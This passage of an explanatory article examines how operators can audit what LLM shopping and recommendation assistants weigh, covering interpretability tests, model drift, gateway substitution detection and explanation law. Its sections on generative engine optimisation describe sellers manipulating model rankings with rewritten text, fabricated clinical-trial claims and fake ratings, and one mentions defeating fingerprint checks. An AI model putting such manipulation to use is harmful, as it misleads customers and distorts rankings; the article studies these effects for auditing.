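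Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude itself, but Anthropic has released the code, which operators can use on open models they run.

### Steering compared with normal use

Suppose an operator finds a feature labelled "trustworthy", increases it until the model recommends a different adviser, and concludes that the model weighs trustworthiness. This conclusion may be wrong, because a large enough increase can push the feature to a level that no real text produces, where it may affect the choice in a way it never does in normal use.

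In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested a well-known feature of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The feature tends to be more active when a question concerns a film, song, city or basketball player that the model does not know. Other researchers had already shown that steering with it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li confirmed this on 400 questions about unfamiliar subjects, where strong steering raised the share that the model declined from 33 to 79 per cent.

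They then changed the feature only at the last token of the subject's name. When they set it near the top of its natural range, the model declined just 1.5 percentage points more often than usual, which could be chance. When they set it to the much higher level reached by steering, the increase was 12 points. The feature can therefore influence the decision, but mostly at levels that do not occur naturally.

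Che and Li propose swapping natural values between matched inputs instead. Suppose a model recommends a certain specialist to 60 per cent of clients who own a business and 20 per cent of similar clients who do not. The researchers copy a feature's value from the business owners' activations into those of the other clients, and the rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent. They then copy the other clients' value into the business owners' activations, and the rate falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The two results, as shares of the original difference, are:

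installation = (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75

removal = (60 − 50)/(60 − 20) = 0.25

This feature would be nearly enough to produce the preference, but the model would mostly keep the preference if the feature were removed. That could happen if another part of the activations carries the same information, as with the two business fields in the earlier client profile.

The feature in Gemma scored 0.12 on installation and 0.07 on removal, and neither score could be distinguished from zero. The test gave a clearly positive result in Pythia-70M, a tiny model, where a set of 147 features for matching a verb to a singular or plural subject scored about 0.95 on both measures.

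The researchers also derived a direction for unfamiliar subjects by subtracting average activations, as Karvonen and Marks did for race. The direction scored 0.27 for installation and 0.61 for removal in Gemma, but 0.89 and 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B. "Unfamiliar subject" would be a reasonable label for Gemma's feature and for both directions, but the three affect the decision quite differently. So a label that accurately describes what activates a feature can still mislead an operator about what the feature does.

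The hiring edit avoids the main problem with strong steering because it moves activations to a point between two groups of ordinary texts. It resembles the removal test, so it is evidence that the race gap depended on that direction. However, Karvonen and Marks edited every token and every layer at once, which may have produced a combination of activations that no real résumé would. That might be why Gemma 3 12B began to accept so many more applicants.

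### Several explanations for one network

Rival explanations can fit a model's outputs equally well, as the headphone example showed, and even full access to the internals does not always settle which is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, a rule that gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

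A network can calculate XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is, and accept either. These methods give the same answers but use different intermediate steps. To determine which method a network uses, researchers normally change its activations and check whether the output changes as it would under that method.

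Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate methods in this way, and both passed perfectly in the same network. They also found many circuits (parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own) and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Incompatible explanations met the usual standards even though the researchers could see every number in the network and try every possible input. An auditor of a much larger model cannot assume that the first explanation to pass such tests is the only one that would pass.

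*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) reported a more reassuring result from a simple copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A standard program extracted 75 circuits, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits looked different, which could suggest that the models copy rare words by a different method.

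The differences mattered little. Connections the program had found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that different circuits can carry out the same calculation, so two different circuits need not be rival explanations. But they do not show that only one account of that calculation would pass Méloux and colleagues' tests, and they warn against treating a single circuit as the unique mechanism. The task studied, copying a word, is also far simpler than choosing an adviser.

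They also found that a lenient test can hide how much a circuit leaves out. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the program did not select. This made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they did in a test that kept only the selected connections. An operator that receives a diagram of how a model reached a recommendation should therefore ask how well the connections in the diagram reproduce the recommendation on their own.

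### From internal findings to weights

An operator with an open model can use these methods alongside its experiments. A feature or a word from the J-lens can suggest an unlisted factor, which the operator can then vary in the input while counting the model's picks. When an experiment finds an effect with two possible causes, as with the colleges, an internal edit can help separate them. An edit takes more work than another round of prompts, and the operator has to check that it did not change other decisions.

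None of these methods yet produces a complete list of factors and weights. A dictionary of features is incomplete, and the features have no fixed weights. In Mistral, the race gap was six times as large with Meta's details as with the bare prompt, although the names on the résumés were the same. A probe could have found race in the activations in both cases without revealing this difference. Karvonen and Marks learned how much race mattered, before and after their edit, by counting which applicants the model accepted.

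## Why a finding may not hold for the next model, user or seller

Suppose the wealth-management firm runs a careful choice experiment in March and finds that its model gives a lot of weight to experience with business owners. By September, this may no longer be true because the provider has changed the model, the firm has switched providers or started serving different clients, or advisers who heard about the result have rewritten their biographies.

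### When the provider changes the model

Allouah and colleagues started their work on ACES, the imitation shop described earlier, with a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. While they were still working, Google replaced it with the official release. They repeated part of their work with the new version, using the same products and changing only their positions on the page.

The coefficient for the top row went from −0.071 to 0.586. If all eight products were identical, the share of picks from the top row would be:

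share = e^β / (1 + e^β)

This gives the top row 48 per cent for the preview and 64 per cent for the official release. The update therefore replaced a slight preference for the bottom row, which few sellers would have noticed, with a preference for the top row.

Sellers would have noticed the change in market shares. The office lamp the model picked most often changed from a TORCHSTAR to a SUNMORY, and the toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa watch and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of market share. A seller who lost that many sales would probably look for the cause in its own price or listing, even though neither had changed.

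A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers ran their main experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant change, but the top-row coefficient of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.344 to 0.659. By the same formula, that is a rise from about 59 to 66 per cent of picks. An outsider cannot tell whether Google had changed the model, how it ran the model or something else.

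An operator can delay some changes by requesting a dated version of a model. Providers often offer both a dated name, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, and a short alias, such as gpt-4o-mini, which they can redirect to a newer version. An operator that uses the alias may get an update without changing its code. An operator that uses the dated name keeps the same version until the provider retires it, and then has to switch to another version and test again.

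Some products also route requests between models, such as by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The weight of a factor is then an average over the models. Suppose one model picks the most-reviewed item 90 per cent of the time and another does so 10 per cent of the time. If the first model handles 80 per cent of requests, the product picks the most-reviewed item 74 per cent of the time. If the first model's share falls to half, the product does so only 50 per cent of the time, although neither model has changed.

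### Detecting a substitute from outside

An operator may also get a different model from the one it pays for when it buys access through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 46 per cent of the services failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

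The researchers developed a test called IRIS that needs only the text a service returns. An auditor requests random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing these, and different models deviate from randomness in different ways. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. She then sends the same requests to the suspect service and measures how unusual its answers would be for the trusted model.

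A gateway that replaces only some requests is harder to catch. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the share of the substitute's answers that the trusted model would almost never give. To have a probability of 1 − δ of seeing at least one such answer, the auditor needs about this many requests:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If the gateway sends 10 per cent of requests to a substitute model and half of the substitute's answers are recognisable, an auditor who makes 60 requests has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one recognisable answer. If the gateway substitutes the model on 5 per cent of requests, the auditor needs 120 for the same chance. When the two models' answers overlap too much for any single answer to identify the substitute, the number of requests needed grows much faster, in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the share of requests sent to the substitute.

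Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on real answers from 17 models, mixing them to imitate a gateway that substitutes another model for 30 per cent of requests. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average and wrongly flagged a service that made no substitutions 1.7 per cent of the time. The detection rate covers only 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. In the other 54, the models were hard to tell apart, often because they were close relatives. This gap matters because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious cheap substitute. In a separate test, however, IRIS distinguished six sizes of the open model Qwen3 well.

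The researchers also compared companies that host the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs of hosts apart. They attribute this to parameter compression and other technical differences, so two companies can honestly offer the same model and still answer measurably differently. But a difference in random digits does not show whether the recommendations differ too.

IRIS also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. An operator that buys directly from the provider may have only the answers it saved earlier. Comparing new answers with these could show that something has changed, but not whether the provider updated the model, compressed it or routed requests elsewhere. A dishonest gateway might also defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

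### Other providers and lesser-known brands

Even if a model never changes, a finding about it may not apply to another provider's model. In 2026, researchers put 215 commercial prompts to ChatGPT and Claude and compared the brands they recommended. On average, only about 35% of the brands that either assistant recommended appeared in both lists (a Jaccard index of 0.35).

Much of this disagreement would have occurred even with a single provider. When the researchers repeated a prompt with the same provider, the index was only 0.50 to 0.61. For lists of five brands, two lists from the same provider share between three and four brands, while two from different providers share between two and three. Switching provider therefore changes about one more brand than repeating the prompt does.

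Anthropic's models also recommended brands from what they had learned in training more often than OpenAI's did, 43 to 52 per cent of the time compared with 8 to 29 per cent. A seller that improves its website can expect less effect, at least in the short term, on a model that often recommends brands without consulting websites.

The benefit also depends on how well known the brand is. In a related audit of about 37,000 runs, researchers sorted 533 brands into five levels of prominence. The leading brands appeared in nearly every relevant search but won only 25 to 41 per cent of the recommendations for which they were in contention. About half of the specialist and regional brands never appeared. A more persuasive description might help a leading brand but not a regional brand whose description the model never reads. Most choice experiments miss this difference because they show the model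 every option.

The researchers sorted failures into three types: the brand did not reach the model, reached it but was not mentioned, or was mentioned but not recommended. When neither provider recommended a brand, the type of failure was the same for both 95 per cent of the time. Agreement rose from 81 per cent for leading brands to almost 100 per cent for regional ones. The highest figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because the two providers will agree almost automatically if nearly all obscure brands fail to reach either model.

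People in the business of AI brand recommendations wrote both audits. They gain if companies believe that each provider and each kind of brand needs its own strategy.

### Whether editing a page works

Sellers who learn what a model weighs have a reason to edit their web pages so that AI systems mention or recommend them more often, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal and colleagues tested edits such as adding quotations, statistics or references. On Perplexity, a public AI search service, adding quotations increased a page's share of the answer by 22 per cent, measured by word count with earlier text weighted more heavily. Adding references or statistics increased results by up to 9 per cent on this measure and up to 37 per cent on a second one.

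A later study, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), tested similar edits on products, games, books and three kinds of question, and found much less improvement. For products, the researchers gave a model ten descriptions, had it recommend five, and recorded whether the edited one moved up. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject brought a statistically significant improvement. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and every edit moved retail products down on average.

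The most effective edit put a summary for the model at the top of the description. For retail products, it left 61 per cent of rankings unchanged, improved 26 per cent and worsened 13 per cent, and the average gain was about a third of a place. Moving the unedited description to the top of the list that the model read raised the product by 2.8 places. A seller would therefore benefit far more from ranking higher in the search that supplies the list than from editing the description.

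Puerto and colleagues say their results differ from the earlier ones because of the measure used. A model can write more words about a product without recommending it sooner. The measure probably explains part of the difference but not all of it, because the one behind the 22 per cent gain on Perplexity already gave more weight to earlier text. The two teams also tested different systems and subjects.

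More recent methods have again produced large gains. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that its method, CORE, put the chosen product first about 80 per cent of the time across four models. CORE adds text to a product page, checks how a model ranks the product and revises the text.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, compared CORE with four other methods on live web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product for each, one original and one rewritten by each method. The versions had the same specifications and almost the same price. If the wording made no difference, each version should have come first about 17 per cent of the time. The CORE version came first 76 per cent of the time on ChatGPT, 68 per cent on Grok and 66 per cent on Gemini.

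Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked the CORE version first only 2.6 per cent of the time and last of the six on average. It most often ranked the original first. The main reason cannot be that Claude read the text without visiting the web pages, because GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Kimi did the same and still favoured CORE. A seller who used CORE to win customers on ChatGPT might therefore lose customers on Claude.

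There are reasons to discount CORE's lead. Three of the six researchers had helped develop it, and they had used ChatGPT's rankings of these same products to improve the CORE text before the final test. On Gemini, with equal prices, CORE came first 82.5 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the six links, but only 24 per cent when they always listed CORE last and 29 per cent when they always listed it first. Order alone is unlikely to explain this difference, so something else may have changed between the runs.

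The results probably differ from those of *C-SEO Bench* largely because the products faced different competitors. Kong and colleagues made each product compete with copies of itself, so almost nothing but the wording differed. Puerto and colleagues made each product compete with other products, which differed in more important ways. In the ACES experiments, a small advantage in ratings likewise mattered much more among otherwise identical products. Rewriting should therefore help sellers of distinctive products less than sellers whose products are nearly the same as their rivals'.

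Sellers can also try to influence what other people write about them. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) presents FramingBench, which tests how the wording of comparison articles affects models' rankings when the products' specifications stay the same. It covers 19 techniques from advertising and communication research, ten kinds of product and seven models, including GPT-5.4. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76 per cent of cases, though a typical technique presumably has a smaller effect. An operator that lets its assistant read independent reviews may therefore still expose it to sellers' persuasion.

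### Tactics that work for unknown reasons

Allouah and colleagues tested whether a seller could increase its sales by having a model rewrite its product title. They gave GPT-4.1 a picture of the shop, the product's features and the market shares of all eight products. They asked it for a more appealing title without invented features, then compared 200 choices made under the old title with 200 made under the new one.

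In 18 of 24 combinations of product category and shopping model, the new title made no statistically significant difference. In the other six, it raised the product's market share by 9.0 to 23.6 percentage points. The average gain was 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tried only one new title for each product, so a seller who tested several might do better.

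One of the successful titles was for a desk pad whose old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector". The new title added "Large", moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front, and shortened the rest. GPT-4.1 picked the desk pad 21.8 points more often as a result. Any of these changes, or several together, could have caused the increase, so the seller would have made the extra sales without knowing which changes were responsible.

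CORE similarly keeps text that improves a product's ranking and revises text that does not, so its user never has to identify what caused the improvement. This is usually enough for a seller, but for an operator or auditor, a tactic's success does not prove the explanation given for it. If adding statistics works, the model may be responding to the numbers, to the extra length or to a feature the seller mentioned alongside them.

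A seller who knows that a title worked, but not why, has to start again with each model and after each update. The same desk-pad title brought a gain of only 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini, and the Gemini result could have been chance. If the seller knew that GPT-4.1 was responding to "Large", for example, they could test whether the other models did too.

### When every seller uses the same tactic

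A tactic can also lose its effect when competitors adopt it. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) studied this by showing three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash) lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 valid trials.

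The researchers estimate that an invented brand needed a rating advantage of less than 0.1 stars to overcome that preference and win half the time. An authoritative claim, such as a made-up clinical trial, let an invented brand with an otherwise identical product win 73 per cent of the time. The effect of more aggressive wording differed between models. With Claude, a moderate claim won 55 per cent of the time and an aggressive one only 9 per cent, while GPT-4o mini responded more strongly as the claim became more aggressive.

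Chu and Hou then added the authoritative language to the descriptions of more invented brands, always keeping the well-known brand's description neutral. Invented brands without that language in their descriptions received no recommendations.

| Invented brands using the language | Share of recommendations for the well-known brand | Average share for each brand using the language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
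| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Some of the decline is unavoidable, because several brands have to share the recommendations that one had received alone. Puerto and colleagues also found that their edits stopped helping when all ten sellers used them, since ten products competing for ten places cannot all move up.

But competition among the invented brands cannot explain why the well-known brand recovered. When one invented brand used the language, the models recommended it about four times as often as the well-known brand. If the language had a fixed effect on a product's score, nine such brands would each have this four-to-one advantage, and the well-known brand's share would be:

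1 / (1 + 9 × 4.05) = 2.7 per cent

The actual figure was 93.8 per cent. The language therefore had a much weaker effect when all the invented brands used it, probably because it no longer distinguished them and the models defaulted to the name they recognised. An operator could correctly measure very different weights for clinical claims in the same model before and after those claims became common.

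Chu and Hou compare the sellers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to act in a way that leaves them all worse off. The comparison only partly fits. Each invented brand had a reason to use the language, since those that did not were never recommended. But none of the invented brands had been recommended before any of them used it, so they had no recommendations to lose. They may still pay to write claims that gain them almost nothing, and customers may read about clinical trials that never took place.

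The decline might be less extreme in a real market. Chu and Hou's sellers all used the same kind of language for otherwise identical products, whereas real sellers would probably vary their claims and invent new ones as the old ones stopped working. Those changes would make it even harder for an operator to rely on an earlier measurement.

### Preferences that have lasted

Some findings have held up better. All three models in ACES favoured low prices, high ratings and many reviews, and four newer Claude models favoured high ratings and low fees when choosing doctors. Popularity claims have also worked on quite different systems. Buecheler and colleagues found that Jev, a model that returns the probability of each choice instead of writing text, resisted most selling points but still responded to the strongest popularity claims.

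An operator can therefore reasonably expect that a new model will usually prefer a better-rated product, other things being equal, but cannot predict how strongly. When one of eight otherwise identical products in ACES was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, GPT-4o failed to choose it about 72 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 about 16 per cent. In the skincare experiment, all three models favoured better ratings, but an invented brand with the smallest rating advantage beat the well-known brand 92 per cent of the time with GPT-4o mini, 83 per cent with Gemini and only 22 per cent with Claude.

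Even the direction of a preference can differ between models. In the Shopify catalogue test described earlier, Claude Haiku and Sonnet often favoured the product with the most reviews, while Opus never did.

Dishonest sellers also have more reason to exploit a preference that lasts from one model to the next, because the same fake rating can work on many models. The fake product that Claude Haiku often bought in the Christmas shopping test had a fake rating.

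## What an operator can promise, restrict and monitor

A customer, a seller or a regulator will eventually ask an operator what its assistant takes into account. Tests can support some answers but not others. Suppose an online shop takes 2,000 past requests, removes the "sponsored" label from the products and sends each request again, and the model's pick changes in 60 of them. The shop can then truthfully say, "In 2,000 tests on this version, removing the sponsor label changed 3% of picks." (The test results and firms in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.)

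An auditor with the same access could check this claim because it gives the version, the number of cases and the change. By the Wilson formula given earlier, the true rate for similar requests is probably between 2.3 and 3.8 per cent. But the shop should also report how often the pick changes when it repeats the same request. If that happens 1 per cent of the time, the label probably has an effect, but at 3 per cent the test shows no sign of one.

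The shop cannot support the claim "the model considers only price and quality", because no test can show that a list of factors is complete. It also cannot claim that the label has no effect, because even if none of the 2,000 picks had changed, the label could still affect up to about 0.15 per cent of similar requests.

An operator can be most confident about its own actions. For example, a shop that promises never to send the model its commission rates can check this in its own logs, including the web pages that the model retrieves. An operator can therefore promise more if it designs the product so that less depends on the model's unknown preferences.

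### Withholding information

The simplest restriction is to leave out a field that should not affect the recommendation. If the wealth-management firm removes advisers' names from their records, the model cannot respond to the gender a name suggests. But it may still respond to a proxy, another feature that carries the same information, such as a pronoun in the biography or membership of a women's business network.

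To look for proxies, the firm can train a simple classifier to predict each adviser's gender from the remaining text. If half the advisers are women, accuracy of about 52 per cent on advisers the classifier has not seen means it has found almost no clues, while 85 per cent means the records still reveal gender. The firm should also ask the recommending model to predict gender, since it may detect clues that the classifier misses. A correct prediction does not prove that the model uses gender to choose advisers, so the firm then has to edit the clues and count how often the model picks each adviser.

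Removing every proxy can make the recommendations worse. A client may learn something useful about an adviser's experience from their membership of a business network. A shop that hides brand names prevents the model from favouring famous brands, but also from using what it knows about each brand's reliability. The firm also has to store the withheld field where the model cannot access it, because the firm needs that field to check whether the recommendations still favour men or women.

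### Letting a rule rank the options

The firm can go further by using the model only to extract facts and having an ordinary program rank the advisers. Suppose the program gives an adviser 4 points if her usual range of assets includes the client's, 3 if she has experience with business owners and the client owns a business, and 1 if she works in the client's region. For the 61-year-old business owner, a local adviser who matches on assets but has no experience with business owners scores 5, while a local adviser who has that experience but does not match on assets scores 4.

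The firm can now explain the recommendation exactly. The first adviser won by one point, and the second would have won by three if she also took clients with this level of assets. The client's age made no difference, because the rule doesn't use it.

The model can still influence the result through the facts it extracts. It might recognise experience with business owners more readily in a formal biography than in a casual one. Even if it gets each fact wrong only 5 per cent of the time, independently, a list of 13 advisers with three facts about each has an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. But these mistakes are easier to find than unknown preferences, because a person can compare each fact with the record. The firm can extract the facts once, have each adviser confirm her own, and repeat this only when her record changes.

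The main drawback is that points cannot easily capture whether an adviser's manner would suit a nervous client. As a compromise, the program could select the three highest-scoring advisers and let the model choose among them. The model's unknown preferences would still affect the choice, but it could not recommend an adviser who scored badly.

### Shuffling, voting and fixing the version

If the model still makes the final choice, the firm can shuffle the list of advisers for every request, as suggested earlier for products. It can also run each request several times, with the advisers in a different order each time, and recommend the one the model picks most often. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and the client waits longer if the firm cannot run them at the same time.

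Taking the majority answer from several runs makes recommendations more consistent but not fairer. Suppose the model chooses between two advisers and recommends the first in 60 per cent of runs. She will win a majority about 68 per cent of the time with five runs and about 85 per cent of the time with 25. This helps if the model picks her because she suits the client, but it increases her unfair advantage if the model picks her because her biography has a warmer tone.

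A firm that requests a dated model version, as described in the previous section, misses later improvements to the model. It should have tests ready for when the provider retires that version.

### A small test plan

The wealth-management firm could save 1,000 past client profiles, with personal details removed, and their adviser records. It would send each profile with its records to the model twice unchanged, then three more times, each with a different single change that the firm has decided should not matter. For the 300 clients who own a business, it would also send a version with a change that should matter. This would take 5,300 requests in total.

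| Change to the request | Picks changed, March | Picks changed, after September update | Result that requires action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.2% | Above 10% |
| Swap the gender suggested by advisers' names | 4.6% | 7.9% | More than 2 points above the "none" row |
| Shuffle the advisers | 5.1% | 5.5% | More than 2 points above the "none" row |
| Change the client's marital status | 4.4% | 5.0% | More than 2 points above the "none" row |
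| Remove the client's business | 41% | 38% | Below 30% |

After the update, swapping the names changed the picks more often than repeating the request did, by 3.7 percentage points. Because this difference is above 2 points, the firm must repeat the test on another 1,000 profiles. If the difference is again above 2 points, the firm either returns to the old version while that version is still available, or removes the names and reruns the whole set.

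The firm should set the thresholds before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to excuse a bad result. With 1,000 profiles, a change that has no effect will exceed the 2-point threshold by chance about 1 per cent of the time, while one that affects an additional 3 per cent of picks will exceed it about 84 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real effects but cause more false alarms, unless the firm also used more profiles.

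The first row has its own threshold because the other comparisons work badly when picks vary a lot. If the model picks each of two advisers half the time, half the picks will change when the firm repeats the requests unchanged. If swapping the names raises one adviser's selection rate from 50 to 60 per cent, half the picks will still change, so the test will miss the effect. To detect it, the firm has to compare each adviser's selection rate before and after the swap.

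In the last row, the firm has to remove every mention of the business, including job titles such as "company founder". This row can reveal that a model has stopped responding to an important factor, which tests for unwanted factors would miss.

The firm should run the set after every change to the model, the system prompt or the format of the records, and once a month in case the provider changes something without notice. It should replace some of the profiles regularly, because its clients will change. When an adviser complains about a factor missing from the table, the firm can add it.

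### A true reason that does not help

Even an operator that knows its decision rule exactly can explain it badly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States with more than $100,000 in assets and a suitable home of its own. Either is enough for a denial. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, was given the rules and the application, and it correctly explained that the family's assets were above the limit. But if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

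The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for. Let C be the cited facts that the person may change, and let each R be a smallest set of facts that is enough for a denial. The explanation is recourse-valid when:

C ∩ R is not empty, for every R

The explanation must cite at least one fact from every separate reason for the denial. The housing explanation cites assets but nothing from the second reason, the home. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others.

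Arunkumar V wrote seven programs based on real rules for public benefits and for access to computer systems. In six of them, when a denial had several reasons, citing just one almost never gave the person a way to reverse it. Arunkumar V then had 20 language models explain denials and checked their explanations against the programs. For denials with several reasons, the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave an explanation the person could use to reverse the denial 92 to 99 per cent of the time. The smallest open models did so 23 to 70 per cent of the time. When there were at least four separate reasons, the weakest commercial model's rate fell to 76 per cent.

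An operator might ask another model to check the explanations, but the result depends on how the request is worded. When GPT-6 Luna rated whether the stated reasons were correct, it gave 84 per cent of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. It rated a recourse-valid explanation above one that was not recourse-valid only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it rated whether changing the cited facts would reverse the decision, it rated the valid explanation higher 97 per cent of the time.

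Telling three of the smaller models to state exactly what the person should change did not help. When the study applied the exact changes they proposed, only 17 to 21 per cent of their explanations led to an approval. Telling models to name every rule behind the denial raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had room to improve.

The models did best when they were given every reason calculated by the program that made the decision. The three smaller models then gave recourse-valid explanations 95 per cent of the time on average. Arunkumar V therefore recommends building explanations from the decision function, the exact procedure that turns an application into an approval or a denial. The program works out the reasons, and the language model only puts them into words. To check that the suggested changes work, the operator can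 then make them to a copy of the application and run the program again.

Models do much worse at explaining a decision when they can't see the rules. The share of recourse-valid explanations from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97 to 58 per cent without the rules, and from 100 to 15 per cent for public housing. An operator that uses one system to make decisions and a chatbot to explain them should therefore give the chatbot the actual reasons.

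In the three sets of benefit rules, 45 to 86 per cent of denials with several reasons rested partly on facts the applicant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. The honest explanation in those cases is that no change the applicant could reasonably make would help, but the study did not measure whether models give that explanation.

The study has a single author, and its cases are artificial combinations of facts, so these percentages do not measure how often real applicants get useless advice. The study also depends on having an exact rule. If a language model chooses the adviser instead, the operator has no short list of rules from which to calculate every reason. The operator can only change the input and run the model again, and may miss a reason nobody thought to test. This is another argument for using an explicit rule for decisions that people may want to challenge.

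### What the law requires operators to explain

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Automatic rejection of a job applicant could also qualify, but a recommendation of headphones normally would not. A firm that leaves the final decision to someone else may still have to provide this information. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

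In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the right requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The company that produced the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit was good.

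The court decided that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

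The court also suggested that, for a credit profile like this one, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. An operator could use a counterfactual test to report, for example, that the model approved the applicant in 3 of 50 runs with an income of €30,000 and in 48 of 50 with an income of €40,000. Sending her the model's own account of its reasons would be risky, because those may not be the principles "actually applied". The court left the national court to decide what was sufficient, so operators cannot assume that one such comparison will always satisfy the law.

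Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), lets people ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. They can ask if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers decisions that a business or public body bases on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

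It is unclear whether this right already applies. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The amendment postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter (Council of the European Union, 2026). Article 86 is in another chapter, which suggests that it applies now.

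However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among the postponed sections. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those sections begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the high-risk rules as postponed but doesn't mention Article 86. An operator whose product screens job applicants would be safer preparing explanations now. It can describe the AI system's role from how it designed the product, and support its account of the decision's "main elements" with counterfactual tests on the applicant's own file. Average results for other applicants would not be enough.

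The EU also requires some platforms to explain their rankings. Under a 2019 regulation on fairness to businesses that use online platforms, a marketplace must tell sellers the main parameters that determine their ranking and why these matter more than others. If sellers can pay for a better position, it must explain how that works. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for platforms that recommend content or products to users. A shop that recommends only its own stock would generally fall outside both rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation, so marketplaces may need to check whether it still applies.

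A choice experiment suits these duties fairly well, because the duties concern general rankings and cover only the main parameters. A marketplace could report that, in its tests, price and ratings affected its assistant's recommendations most. It would have to repeat the experiment after a model update.

In the United States, the duty to give reasons is clearest for credit. Regulation B requires lenders to state the principal reasons when they turn down an application. According to the official guidance as of October 2026, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If five separate rules each justify a denial, a lender that follows this guidance may leave one out, and an applicant who fixes the other four problems would still be denied.

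A lender with a scorecard can find the principal reasons by checking where the applicant lost the most points. If a language model makes the decision, the lender can test which changes to the application would reverse it, but an untested factor might have mattered more than any it found. The lender also cannot just copy the model's stated reasons into the letter, since they may leave out a factor that mattered, as they did in the earlier loan test.
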